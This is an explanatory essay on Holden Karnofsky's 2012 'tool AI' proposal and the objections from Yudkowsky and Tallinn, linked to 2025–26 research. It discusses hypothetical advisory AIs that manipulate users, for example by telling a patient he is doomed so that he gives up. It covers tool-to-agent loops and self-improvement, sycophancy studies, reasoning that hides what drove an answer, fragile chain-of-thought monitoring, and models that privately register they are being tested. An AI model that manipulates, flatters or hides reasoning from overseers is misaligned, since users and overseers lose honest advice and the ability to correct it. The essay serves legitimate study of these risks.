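# Holden Karnofsky's "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" (2012) and the original tool AI proposal

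## The Singularity Institute and what Karnofsky meant by a tool AI

"Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" is an essay that Holden Karnofsky posted in May 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors. The Singularity Institute (the Institute) was a small charity working on the dangers of advanced AI. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

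GiveWell and the Institute shared part of their audience. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky mentioned that people had asked him several times what he thought of donating to the Institute. He answered then that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but that the Institute was not a strong place to give. GiveWell could also say that the question was outside its scope, since it concentrated on fields such as international aid. That changed in September 2011, when it set up GiveWell Labs, an arm open to any kind of giving opportunity, with $1 million committed. The Institute was small even by these standards. In a February 2011 interview that Karnofsky (2011) wrote up, its staff put its spending at about $500,000 a year.

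The verdict of 2012 was no recommendation. Karnofsky went further and argued that, given the Institute's finances at the time, withholding money was probably better for its own mission than donating. Losing donors would push it to improve, and he thought its approach to AI might make a catastrophe more likely. GiveWell stood behind the verdict, but the arguments were his alone. Some of them concerned the Institute's competence as an organisation. The rest concerned its case for its work, which he restated roughly like this:

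1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years somebody will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and will try to make that number as high as it can.
3. Its intelligence will let it reshape the world to that end, and humans will not be able to stop it.
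4. So the utility function had better fit what humans want. An AGI with a "Friendly" function would change the world for the better, and one with an "Unfriendly" function would in effect wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. The things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible, so the function will be Unfriendly unless its designers take great care.
6. Somebody therefore needs to develop a "Friendliness theory" in time for the first powerful AGI, and either build a Friendly AI with it or pass it to those who will.

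Karnofsky had told the Institute's staff in the 2011 interview that he agreed an Unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence. With his tool proposal, he challenged the second item on the list, the assumption that an AGI will have a utility function and act on it.

### The Google Maps analogy

Karnofsky modeled a different kind of AGI on Google Maps, meaning the complete software package, including the map on the screen. When a user asks for directions, the software scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The user can print that route, send it to a phone, or change some settings to get another. The software plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no goal that it could advance by tricking him into taking one.

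He thought that practically all software worked this way, or easily could. His examples included Google Search, the chess program Rybka and Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. On television Watson spoke its answers, which put it in what he called agent mode. The same program could just as well list its top candidate answers with a score beside each, and leave the speaking to somebody else. Tool and agent in his sense can therefore share all of their intelligence. They differ in what the programmer does with the result:

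| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D | Calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a data set D |
| Step 2 | Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, which other actions also score well | Execute A |

For a route planner, A is a route, P could be speed of arrival, and D is the map plus the traffic records. The tool treats D as fixed, except perhaps for a few safe look-ups that its programmers have approved in advance. If more data would help, the tool suggests collecting it in the summary and explains why.

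The definition also carries a condition, which is that programmers can separate the calculation from whatever follows it. Karnofsky believed they could do this with most or all modern software. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence itself comes apart in this way, with the listing and scoring of possible actions happening before anybody or anything performs one. (He leaned on the same guess for his further claim that AGI would be a tool by default.)

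In a made-up example of what changes at step 2, a traveller wants to reach an airport as quickly as possible, and the program knows three routes.

| Route | Predicted time | Time it would really take |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Ring road | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Bridge | 25 minutes | 70 minutes |

The bridge closed this morning, but the data set is from last night, so the prediction for the bridge is badly wrong. Anyone who goes that way will have to turn back at the barrier. If the score is the negative of the predicted travel time, the three routes score −40, −35 and −25, and the program picks the bridge.

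When run as a tool, the program now shows the bridge route on a map with an estimate of 25 minutes, and lists the ring road and the motorway underneath. The traveller heard about the closure on the radio, so she rules out the bridge. The program ranks the two remaining routes, and she drives the ring road in 35 minutes. When run as an agent, the same program with the same scores steers the car to the bridge, and the trip takes 70 minutes. The program makes the same mistake in both runs, but in the tool run a person has a chance to catch it before it affects the trip.

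How much the gap helps depends on what the person can see before acting. If the traveller had missed the news, or if the screen had shown "25 minutes" and no map, she would have driven to the barrier herself. The "summarise" step in the definition is therefore very important, and even more so when the plan comes from a machine vastly more intelligent than its user.

The same gap also helps when the predictions are right but the request was bad. Suppose the bridge is open after all but charges a toll that the traveller would never pay. She forgot to mention tolls, but the tool shows her this one, so she changes the request. Karnofsky made this point in 2011 about what Yudkowsky had called the hidden complexity of wishes, the problem that a wish put into words leaves out most of what the wisher cares about. In emails made public in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011),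 he accepted that the problem applies to an AI built to bring about an outcome, but replied that his AI was built only to report.

### The program in the 2011 emails

Those emails also contain the most exact version of the proposal. Jaan Tallinn was a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Institute. The Institute's staff had named him to Karnofsky as one of their two most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky had answered that talking to him might help change his mind. On the phone, on 10 May 2011, Karnofsky asked why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions could not simply report them. Three days later he had reduced the idea to two lines of code: compute a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, then print it. On 15 May he brought in Google Maps, and on 18 May he sent a fuller sketch of what the two of them came to call the Google Maps AGI. With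 its punctuation tidied and some variables renamed, it goes:

```
scoring_rule = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())

for each action in all_possible_actions:
    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
    score = scoring_rule(outcome)
    if score beats the best score so far:
        leading_action = action

report(leading_action)
```

In the top line, `process_user_input` takes in the user's request and `construct_utility_function` turns it into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky required only that together they understand a speaker about as well as a human would. The loop then works through a fixed list of possible actions. For each one, `prediction_function` estimates what would happen if someone took it, using a fixed body of data larger than any human could process. The program scores the predicted outcome and stores the action if no earlier one scored higher.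 When the list runs out, the program reports the winning action instead of performing it. `report` opens a display like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into its component parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers. He imagined that researchers would work out how humans get from data to predictions and then run the same method on better hardware with more data. He cited arithmetic as a precedent. Once people had figured out how to make computers do it, the computers vastly surpassed humans almost overnight, without rewriting any of their own code. He expected prediction to go the same way, so he saw no need for an AGI to arise through self-improvement.

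Tallinn replied that `prediction_function` was the part that worried him. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, thought that even this left too much out, and listed four components that the program would need. It has to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a good plan without trying every possible one, and explain the plan to the user. He called these components "magical", meaning that nobody had yet described how they would work. He seems clearly right about the third. Real route planners do not check every route, and a loop over every action open to a person or a government would never finish. Karnofsky's sketch loops over `all_possible_actions` without addressing this problem. The sketch still makes clear what he meant, but it is far from a design.

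After their discussion, Karnofsky thought that he and Tallinn disagreed mostly about philosophy (how to handle uncertainty and small probabilities) and about how people would likely use such an AI, and much less about computer science. His remarks appear in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a 2011 LessWrong post.

### Why he denied that a tool wants anything

The first line of the sketch contains a utility function, which seems at odds with a proposal that is supposed to do without one. Karnofsky answered in the 2012 post that neither the calculation nor the summary, nor the two together, amounts to an instruction to maximise a parameter. The program finds the action that *would* maximise P and describes it. Similarly, a spreadsheet that picks out the largest figure in a column is not trying to make that figure larger. This is what he meant by calling it a category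 error to describe a tool as "wanting" something.

In the airport example, the program scores the drive but not the map it shows on the screen. It never chooses between ways of drawing the map based on which will get the traveller moving sooner, so nothing in the program favours a misleading map over an accurate one.

Karnofsky granted that Google Maps can be described *as if* it were maximising something, because one can fit a utility function to its behaviour or to any other set of actions. For example, if a function gives 1 to displaying exactly what the program displayed today and 0 to everything else, the program maximised that function today. A parked car likewise maximises a function that gives 1 to standing still. Since an observer can make up such a function after the fact for any behaviour, it can't be used to predict what the program will do tomorrow.

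If a program uses a utility function to choose its actions, the function helps us predict what the program will do. If a false report would raise the function's value, and the program can work that out, we should expect a false report. Karnofsky claims that no function governs a tool's reports in this way. Whether that is true of a given machine depends on how its programmers build `report`. Later in 2012, in a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky specified that the display and the answers to users' questions should each come from a fixed algorithm, with no utility function driving either. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain superhuman plans to people this way, an objection that concerns the tool's safety.

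### Tools and Oracles

People who worried about AI had for years discussed a related idea, the Oracle AI, which only answers questions. Karnofsky knew of two versions. In one, the AI is Unfriendly and has its own utility function, and its makers keep it in a "box" and hope to control it by force. In the other, the makers design its utility function so carefully that it "wishes" to answer helpfully, which he thought was likely to be as hard as making a Friendly AI. A tool in his sense has no motives, so its makers have none to contain or perfect. It can misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, as the route planner did with the bridge, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery.

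He complained that the literature overlooked this possibility. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom seemed to him to assume, in a 2012 paper on Oracle AI, that an oracle would be an agent kept in a box. People often cited a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro to him as proof that an AGI would have goals, but Omohundro had included goals in his definition of AI.

Karnofsky had distinguished tools from Oracles less sharply a year earlier. On the phone with Tallinn, he had introduced his idea as something that some people call Oracle AI, and on 26 May 2011 he wrote that he thought of the Google Maps AGI as a form of Oracle. Yudkowsky kept the word "Oracle" and called the tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", meaning an Oracle that answers with plans and does not rewrite its own code. This name doesn't quite fit Karnofsky's proposal. Karnofsky allowed that developers might put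 a tool through self-improvement, as long as the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. The name also leaves out the feature he cared about most, that nothing in the machine selects its answers for their effect on the reader.

### What a tool would be for

Karnofsky thought a tool AI could be dangerous. In the emails he called the Google Maps AGI "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. A greedy or malicious owner could ask it for superweapons. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning owner who accepted checks from other people. He wanted it to do a great deal of useful work. He was not asking people to stop at tools, and if they eventually chose to build an agent, he thought a tool would give them a much safer way to do it.

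One benefit was that people could examine a tool's reasoning and predictions without fearing that it was deliberately misleading them. They could also use it to work on Friendly AI itself, and Karnofsky expected it to help so much that earlier work on Friendliness theory might become moot. He had made a stronger version of the argument to Tallinn, in which the tool did not need general intelligence. A specialised AI that could only do philosophy, but at a superhuman level, might quickly surpass everything the Institute had produced. If that is right, donors in 2012 had little reason to fund the theory in advance, so the tool proposal was also an argument about where their money should go.

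The remaining use was to test a utility function before giving it to any agent. Karnofsky explained this in a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, using the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an agent that chooses its actions to collect the most reward. He supposed that somebody had found an approximation of AIXI efficient enough to run. The programmers would have it compute the best policy, a plan for how to act, and print that policy in readable form. They could then ask the program how the policy would affect particular things. The program would contain no procedure for carrying out the policy.

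If a policy the program produced looked destructive, its users would adjust the program, for instance by changing the utility function, and run it again. Once a policy looked safe and desirable, they would carry it out by some means other than the AIXI agent. They would consider automating more of the process only after the program had reliably produced good policies over many such rounds. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI in particular could not be used this way, because its formalism can only express goals about its own sensory input and its users would not know how it represents the world. Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI because it was unusually precise, and that he was not recommending it as a path to AGI.

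As Karnofsky understood it, the Institute planned to choose a utility function by theory alone, check the argument as carefully as possible, and switch on the agent. Any flaw in the function would then show up when the agent had already begun to reshape the world. Under his procedure, the programmers would at least have a chance of finding the flaw in a printout.

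## Whether an AI that only gives advice would be safe

Karnofsky thought a tool AGI would be far safer than an agent AGI because he saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users. He did not think this held if the user was greedy or malicious. When he discussed such users with Tallinn in 2011, Karnofsky worried more about a person using the system to gain control of the world than about somebody connecting it to a program with a destructive goal. He thought the first reckless and unethical person to switch on a tool AGI would probably succeed, because even a week's head start might be enough to develop superweapons.

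Tallinn took this as rough agreement that the system was not safe. Karnofsky took it as a reason to doubt the Institute's research, since a greedy user would ignore Friendliness theory anyway. That is a fair criticism of the research, but it doesn't make the tool safer. His claim about safety has to be judged by whether a well-meaning user would get honest advice without harm in the process.

### The search behind the advice

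Yudkowsky spent the second of his reply's four points on this case. He began with how a real planner searches. To build something like Google Maps, he would start with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. A* repeatedly extends whichever partial route has the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the travel time so far and h is an estimate of the time still to go. If h never overestimates, A* finds the fastest route. When that takes too long, programmers can multiply h by a weight w greater than 1. The search then usually looks at fewer routes, but it only guarantees a route at most w times as long as the best one. If the fastest drive takes 30 minutes and w is 1.5, the program may return a drive of 45 minutes. The user's goal and the map haven't changed, only the shortcut.

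Planning a route is an easy case, because straight-line distance gives a decent estimate of the distance left to travel. On a Rubik's Cube, anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but nobody has a perfect measure of how far apart two positions are. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by working out the structure of the puzzle and writing new kinds of programs. He argued that a planner able to outdo humanity on such problems would need to do original computer science and write its own code.

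Some LessWrong commenters correctly objected that Google Maps doesn't do this, but Karnofsky had told Tallinn that he wasn't necessarily describing a narrow program.

The advice therefore depends on both the goal and which plans the search finds easily, so checking the goal is not enough. Karnofsky has a decent answer, which is that his users read the plan itself, however the program found it. But safety then depends almost entirely on whether they can judge what they read.

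### Scoring the explanation

Of the four components that Yudkowsky called magical, the one that explains the plan to the user matters most here, because he doubted that people could judge the plans. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, advised you to move a pawn to avoid losing the game, the full explanation would be a tree of billions of move sequences. Similarly, if a planning Oracle proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, no human could verify that the protein would fold as predicted. He expected that after a dozen answers like this, people would tell the program to favor plans that its users can understand, and it would then be selecting its output partly by its effect on human minds.

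Viliam_Bur, a LessWrong commenter, gave an example of how a program that only gives advice could cause harm, and Yudkowsky simplified it. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that he will kill himself after reading the report, which would get rid of the disease at no cost, as he asked. The program gives this answer because nobody told it to count his death as a failure, not because his death is one of its goals.

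One could try to prevent this by choosing a better standard for scoring reports. Yudkowsky considered three: accuracy, the outcome the report leads to, and the reader's happiness. A made-up case shows the problem with each. A treatment cures 90% of patients who take it, and almost nobody recovers without it, but it always has unpleasant side effects. Two-thirds of patients accept it when they hear the truth.

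| Report to the patient | Chance that its prediction comes true | Chance that the patient recovers | Patient's happiness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With treatment you will very likely recover, but the side effects are unpleasant." | 90% | 60% | 5 |
| "Nothing can help you. You will die soon." | 99%, because he gives up | 1% | 1 |
| "The treatment always works and has no side effects." | 0% | 90% | 8 |
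| "You are not ill." | 0% | 1% | 10 |

A program that scores reports by accuracy tells the patient he is doomed. If it scores them by recovery, it lies about the treatment, and if it scores them by happiness, it tells him he is healthy. The honest report loses every time. (Yudkowsky's own example for happiness was that the program would push people towards taking drugs.)

Rewarding the program for honest probabilities, instead of for being right, does not fix the problem in the accuracy column. The Brier score, a common way to do this, penalises a forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest 90% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and an honest 99% forecast has one of about 0.01. If the program takes into account how its words will affect the patient, it still scores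 better by making him give up, because that makes his future easier to predict.

All these failures require a program that compares reports by their consequences. Karnofsky's tool, with its fixed display, would not do this. Several commenters defended him by arguing that a tool would work out the answer first and format it separately, so somebody would have to program the manipulation in. Others replied that a general-purpose predictor would treat its own output as one more fact about the world, without anybody telling it to.

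The defence works as long as a fixed display is good enough, but Yudkowsky gave a reason to think it would not be. In his example, two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A display can't list every effect of each plan, and choosing which effects to show requires some model of what people care about. Google Maps can show only times, distances and tolls because its programmers know in advance what drivers want to know, but nobody could write such a list for every plan an AGI might propose. Needing such a model does not mean choosing words to steer people, though, and Yudkowsky allowed that a superhuman planner might be explained without any reasoning about its audience, although he thought this would be hard at the least.

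### Side effects of working out the answer

A program could also do damage before it reports anything. In a 2011 phone call, Tallinn gave the example of an Oracle that turns the whole planet into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute, to produce or test an answer. He later turned this worry into a test for anyone with a seemingly safe design. The Oracle is asked something very hard, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) or whether a given program will ever halt. Tallinn assumed that the Oracle prefers a future in which it has answered the question, has powerful subsystems working towards that, and may know physics better than we do. The designer must then say what mechanism guarantees that the computation has no harmful side effects.

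Karnofsky replied only that this sounded reasonable for someone worried that their Oracle was unsafe, but he had already addressed most of the issue. The program he described runs on the hardware it has and never decides to get more. If a question were too hard for it, it would run out of time or return a poor answer. He also rejected Tallinn's first assumption, since on his account a tool doesn't prefer any future.

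Other critics raised the related worry that a system may need to gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that under his definition, the tool has to ask its user for more data. Once a certain kind of request had proved harmless, the programmers could let the tool skip human review for that kind while still requiring it for other requests.

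This is a good answer for the program that Karnofsky sketched, because anyone can read its code and see that nothing in it acquires more hardware. It is weaker if the prediction function is a large learned system, because its builders don't write the search inside it. Tallinn had pointed out that almost every AI contains parts whose explicit purpose is to maximise something. Karnofsky said that people close to the Institute had often made this argument to him, but that it made sense to him only for programs designed to rewrite their own code or collect their own data.

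### AIXI and models that nobody can read

The two sides came closest to a technical argument when they discussed AIXI, the idealised agent whose plans Karnofsky had proposed to print and inspect. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those weights. Running it exactly would take unlimited computing power.

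Yudkowsky answered that the printout would mean nothing to its readers. The programs inside AIXI only have to predict the next piece of sensory data, a 0 or a 1. One program might model the world as atoms, another as quantum fields, and another as something no human would recognise, and AIXI's prediction can be a sum over many such programs. Its plans consist only of motor outputs. No part of the calculation is labelled "person" or "city", so users can't find the parts that would show how a plan would affect people.

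Karnofsky agreed that making a program's reasoning understandable to people was hard, but he thought software developers did it regularly. Google Maps doesn't work out routes the way he does, and he couldn't understand a dump of its calculations. The route map still shows him what the program predicts and roughly why. He thought that building such interfaces and improving a program by trial and error was safer and faster than proving it safe before running it.

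Yudkowsky didn't think the analogy carried over to AI. He pointed out that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms. He said it would be hard to find out why such a system had recommended a film, or why a neural network had classified something as positive. He wanted parts of his own AI to stay understandable to its programmers, and guessed that achieving this might be 30% of the total difficulty. Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix programmers had good interfaces for seeing why their system made its choices. He asked the Institute for detailed examples of software where the tool approach had failed.

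### Flattery and hidden reasoning in today's models

Today's chatbots, which are neural networks that most people use for advice, are a better test case than either man had in 2012. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that current general-purpose AI learns mostly from two objectives, predicting how a text continues and giving answers that human raters will like. The second objective is close to the happiness column in the table above. Karnofsky's tool has a fixed display that nobody optimised for its effect on readers. In a chatbot, the same network works out the answer and words it, and training for raters' approval has shaped how it does both.

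Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either flattered them or did not. Flattery left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted that model more.

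This counts against the claim that a system which only gives advice has no tendency to mislead, although it is much less extreme than a superhuman planner talking a patient into despair. Training on approval can produce that tendency without anyone writing an instruction to deceive. The ratings are also a problem for Karnofsky's safeguard, since he relied on users to notice bad advice and these users preferred it.

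Karnofsky also expected a tool to give people a transparent view of its reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

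The written reasoning is still useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that this misses some cases and may be fragile. The warning looks justified so far. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

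Interpretability researchers can also study the network directly instead of relying on the model's own account. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, but has now shifted towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Yudkowsky was right that this kind of understanding would not come naturally.

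Karnofsky's faith in interfaces also has some support. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built something close to what he had in mind. They trained one copy of a language model to turn another model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a text description, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from that text. The pair is rewarded when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so a description does not score better for pleasing or persuading its reader. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method picked up cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers needed to corroborate the audit findings with independent methods, and did, because the training doesn't directly reward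 descriptions for being faithful or even readable.

### Scientist AI

In their 2025 paper, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data it has, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Karnofsky's tool recommends an action, whereas Scientist AI would mainly estimate how likely a statement is to be true or an event is to happen, given a question and context. People could use it for research or to check an AI agent. As a check, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

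Several features of the design answer objections from 2012:

- **Self-fulfilling reports.** The system can make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything else. In the disease example, it would predict the patient's future as if he never read the report, so a prediction of doom could not score well by coming true. A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply had mentioned a similar fix, asking the Oracle what would happen if a random event caused its answer to be thrown away. As a further safeguard, a second copy of the system could withhold predictions that would themselves influence events such as elections.
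- **Unreadable reasoning.** Each answer comes with a summary, and a person or another AI can ask for the justification of any step in it, much as scientists do in peer review.
- **Hidden goals.** The training objective is fixed and does not depend on what happens in the real world, so the system gains nothing in training by changing the world. The objective also has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it.

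The prediction for an imagined world is the most convincing of these, because it removes the reward for manipulation instead of relying on the user to notice it. Its drawback is that a patient who asks what will happen to him wants to know about the world in which he has read the answer. The promise about computing power is harder to assess, because it holds only in the limit and any real system will fall short by an unknown amount. The paper is a research plan without equations, so Yudkowsky's old demand for mathematics that a neutral judge could inspect still applies.

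A malicious user could ask a Scientist AI how to build a dangerous new weapon, or feed it the results of each action and so turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, but they propose to deal with it through technical guardrails, security around the system, and law.

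## Whether advanced AI would be built as a tool and stay one

A safe tool does little good if developers build agents instead. Karnofsky thought that for the most part they would not, and that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He reasoned roughly like this:

1. Practically all existing software can run as a tool and usually does, and software keeps overtaking people in surprising new fields.
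2. Intelligence seems to involve scoring actions before carrying out any.
3. Programmers can therefore leave out the last step.

In June 2011, Karnofsky had told Tallinn that he expected programmers to build AGI as a tool. He argued that software that advises people is the most useful and safest kind for them, and that it has mostly been easy to write. He therefore wanted anyone who expected AGI to be different to explain why.

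Karnofsky admitted that some routes to AGI might not allow a tool mode. For example, somebody might copy a human brain into a computer and enhance it without understanding it. But he argued that this would not help the Institute's case, because nobody could give such a machine a Friendly utility function either. He challenged his critics to name a route on which designers could write a utility function by hand but could not replace "execute" with "report".

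Yudkowsky challenged the first premise with counterexamples. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person's approval. Factory robots move their own arms, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overestimate the share of software that gives advice because that is the software they see. He also thought the drawbacks of involving a person outweigh the benefits more often than not.

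These examples don't show that a tool version is impossible. An engine controller could display its preferred fuel mix and wait for the driver to approve it, but drivers wouldn't want to buy that car. Karnofsky's premises therefore give much better support to the claim that people *could* build AGI as a tool than to the claim that they *would*. The second claim depends on people still wanting advice when an AI could do the job for them.

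### The charge of neglect

Karnofsky was bothered that the Institute had published almost nothing on why AGI would have to be an agent. Supporters had referred him to a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, and Anna Salamon as the clearest statement of its position. That paper covered question-answering AI in a couple of sentences and cited the Oracle paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on its dangers. Karnofsky thought that Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper and Omohundro's, the other usual reference, both assumed that AGI would be an agent.

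The closest thing Karnofsky found to a discussion of tool AI was "Dreams of Friendliness", a blog post in which Yudkowsky asked why an AI could not just answer questions without having goals. Yudkowsky's answer was that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn, pick an answer out of all possible responses, and improve its own code until it is powerful enough. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that it did not address the comparison with ordinary software. His objection seems fair, since a route planner also chooses which partial route to look at next, and this doesn't lead it to steer the car. Karnofsky noticed that two commenters, Denis Bider and Shane Legg, seemed to have something like a tool in mind, but the discussion ended unresolved.

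In the third point of his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky argued that tool AI was not obvious enough for the Institute to be negligent in not discussing it. The AI pioneers John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had not proposed it, and the leading AI textbook discussed the risks of AI for three and a half pages without mentioning it. Other people had their own "obvious" solutions. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AI that values a certain kind of complexity, so the Institute, he said, could not have answered every such proposal in advance.

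This is a decent answer to the accusation of negligence, but it gives no reason to expect agents. Muehlhauser conceded more after reading a draft of the post. He told Karnofsky he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and he put the tool objection in the second group.

### A loop around the tool

In the 2011 emails, Tallinn argued that building a tool first would not be enough. The tool would also have to be free of side effects and impossible to use for making another kind of AGI. He summarized Karnofsky's position as saying that all three conditions were at least 99% likely to hold together. If the conditions are independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7%. Tallinn put the combined probability at less than 10% just because there were "too many ANDs", and probably below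 1% once he considered other evidence. Karnofsky answered that the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough.

Tallinn's simplest route from tool to agent was a short "master" program. In outline, it needs only a few lines:

```
repeat:
    action = ask_tool(goal, data)
    execute(action)
    data = data + result of the action
```

A tool that only recommends actions can be placed in a loop that carries out each recommendation and requests the next one. Tallinn imagined a master program that repeatedly queries the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Somebody could connect such a program to the tool on purpose, or a bug could do it.

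Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop was probably trivial. But he thought a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded person with a body, though it would probably still find a way to overpower people. He also doubted that people would want to add the loop. Google Maps drives your car only if you connect the car to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". The example was a poor one because, as Yudkowsky pointed out a year later, AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in making another Google Maps.

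The tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, a later LessWrong post, describes a user who asks a tool for the best realistic plan to reach some goal. A good plan makes effective use of whatever the user controls, and the most effective thing the user controls may well be the AI, so the best plan may be to let it act. Karnofsky would have answered that the user can still refuse, but the user would then be rejecting the plan that the tool rates highest.

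### Asking the tool to improve itself

Tallinn's second route was to ask the tool for improvements to its own code. He thought this would be by far the easiest gain for developers who did not worry about safety. Software teams are always looking for programming talent, he wrote, so they would use an early AGI as a programmer. He compared this to how programmers already use a compiler, which translates code for a computer, to compile newer versions of the same compiler.

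Karnofsky doubted that a tool AI would need to improve itself, since a developer with a working tool would first ask it for medical advances or weapons. He also thought it might be unable to improve itself much, because he expected it to copy the human method of prediction, which came from millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes, so a non-human mind would probably find plenty of easy improvements.

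Karnofsky's more interesting argument was that improving general intelligence by trial and error requires a way to measure it. A chess program can improve by trial and error because its programmers can simulate the game and see who wins. He thought that doing the same for general intelligence would require either a perfect simulation of the world or a formal account of what general intelligence is. Anyone with such an account could build AGI directly. He concluded that this kind of self-improvement would come with or after AGI, and that any program capable of it would already be a very useful tool.

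They agreed on more than this suggests. Karnofsky was willing to bet that developers would use a budding AGI in every way that was "clearly 'safe'", such as asking it for improvements and considering them, or having specialised programs improve particular parts in a loop. He did not expect developers to give the AGI an open-ended task with full permission to intervene in the world.

### Competition and the cost of waiting for people

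The remaining route from tool to agent was competition. In May 2011 Tallinn described several groups, each owning a Google Maps AGI and under pressure to improve its predictions, sabotage its rivals, and cut the time its system spends waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure, especially towards sabotage, but did not think it mattered much, because the first reckless owner would probably win before there were several.

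In the 2012 post, Karnofsky argued that conventional wisdom says not to let a computer act in the world until you are very sure that it will help. He thought a programmer who ignores this to gain power will not slow down to apply Friendliness theory either, so the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. Muehlhauser argued that agents are powerful enough to tempt somebody, so even if six teams are careful and build only tools, the seventh may build an agent and destroy the world. If each of seven teams independently has a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them refrain is only 48%.

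Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later turned the point about waiting into a general economic argument based on Amdahl's law, according to which the slowest remaining step limits how much you gain by speeding up the others. Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to produce a plan and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the total falls from 60 minutes to 10.5, and the person now accounts for about 95% of it. Speeding up the program further can save at most another 30 seconds, whereas removing the person would save 10 minutes, so the reason to turn the tool into an agent gets stronger as the tool improves.

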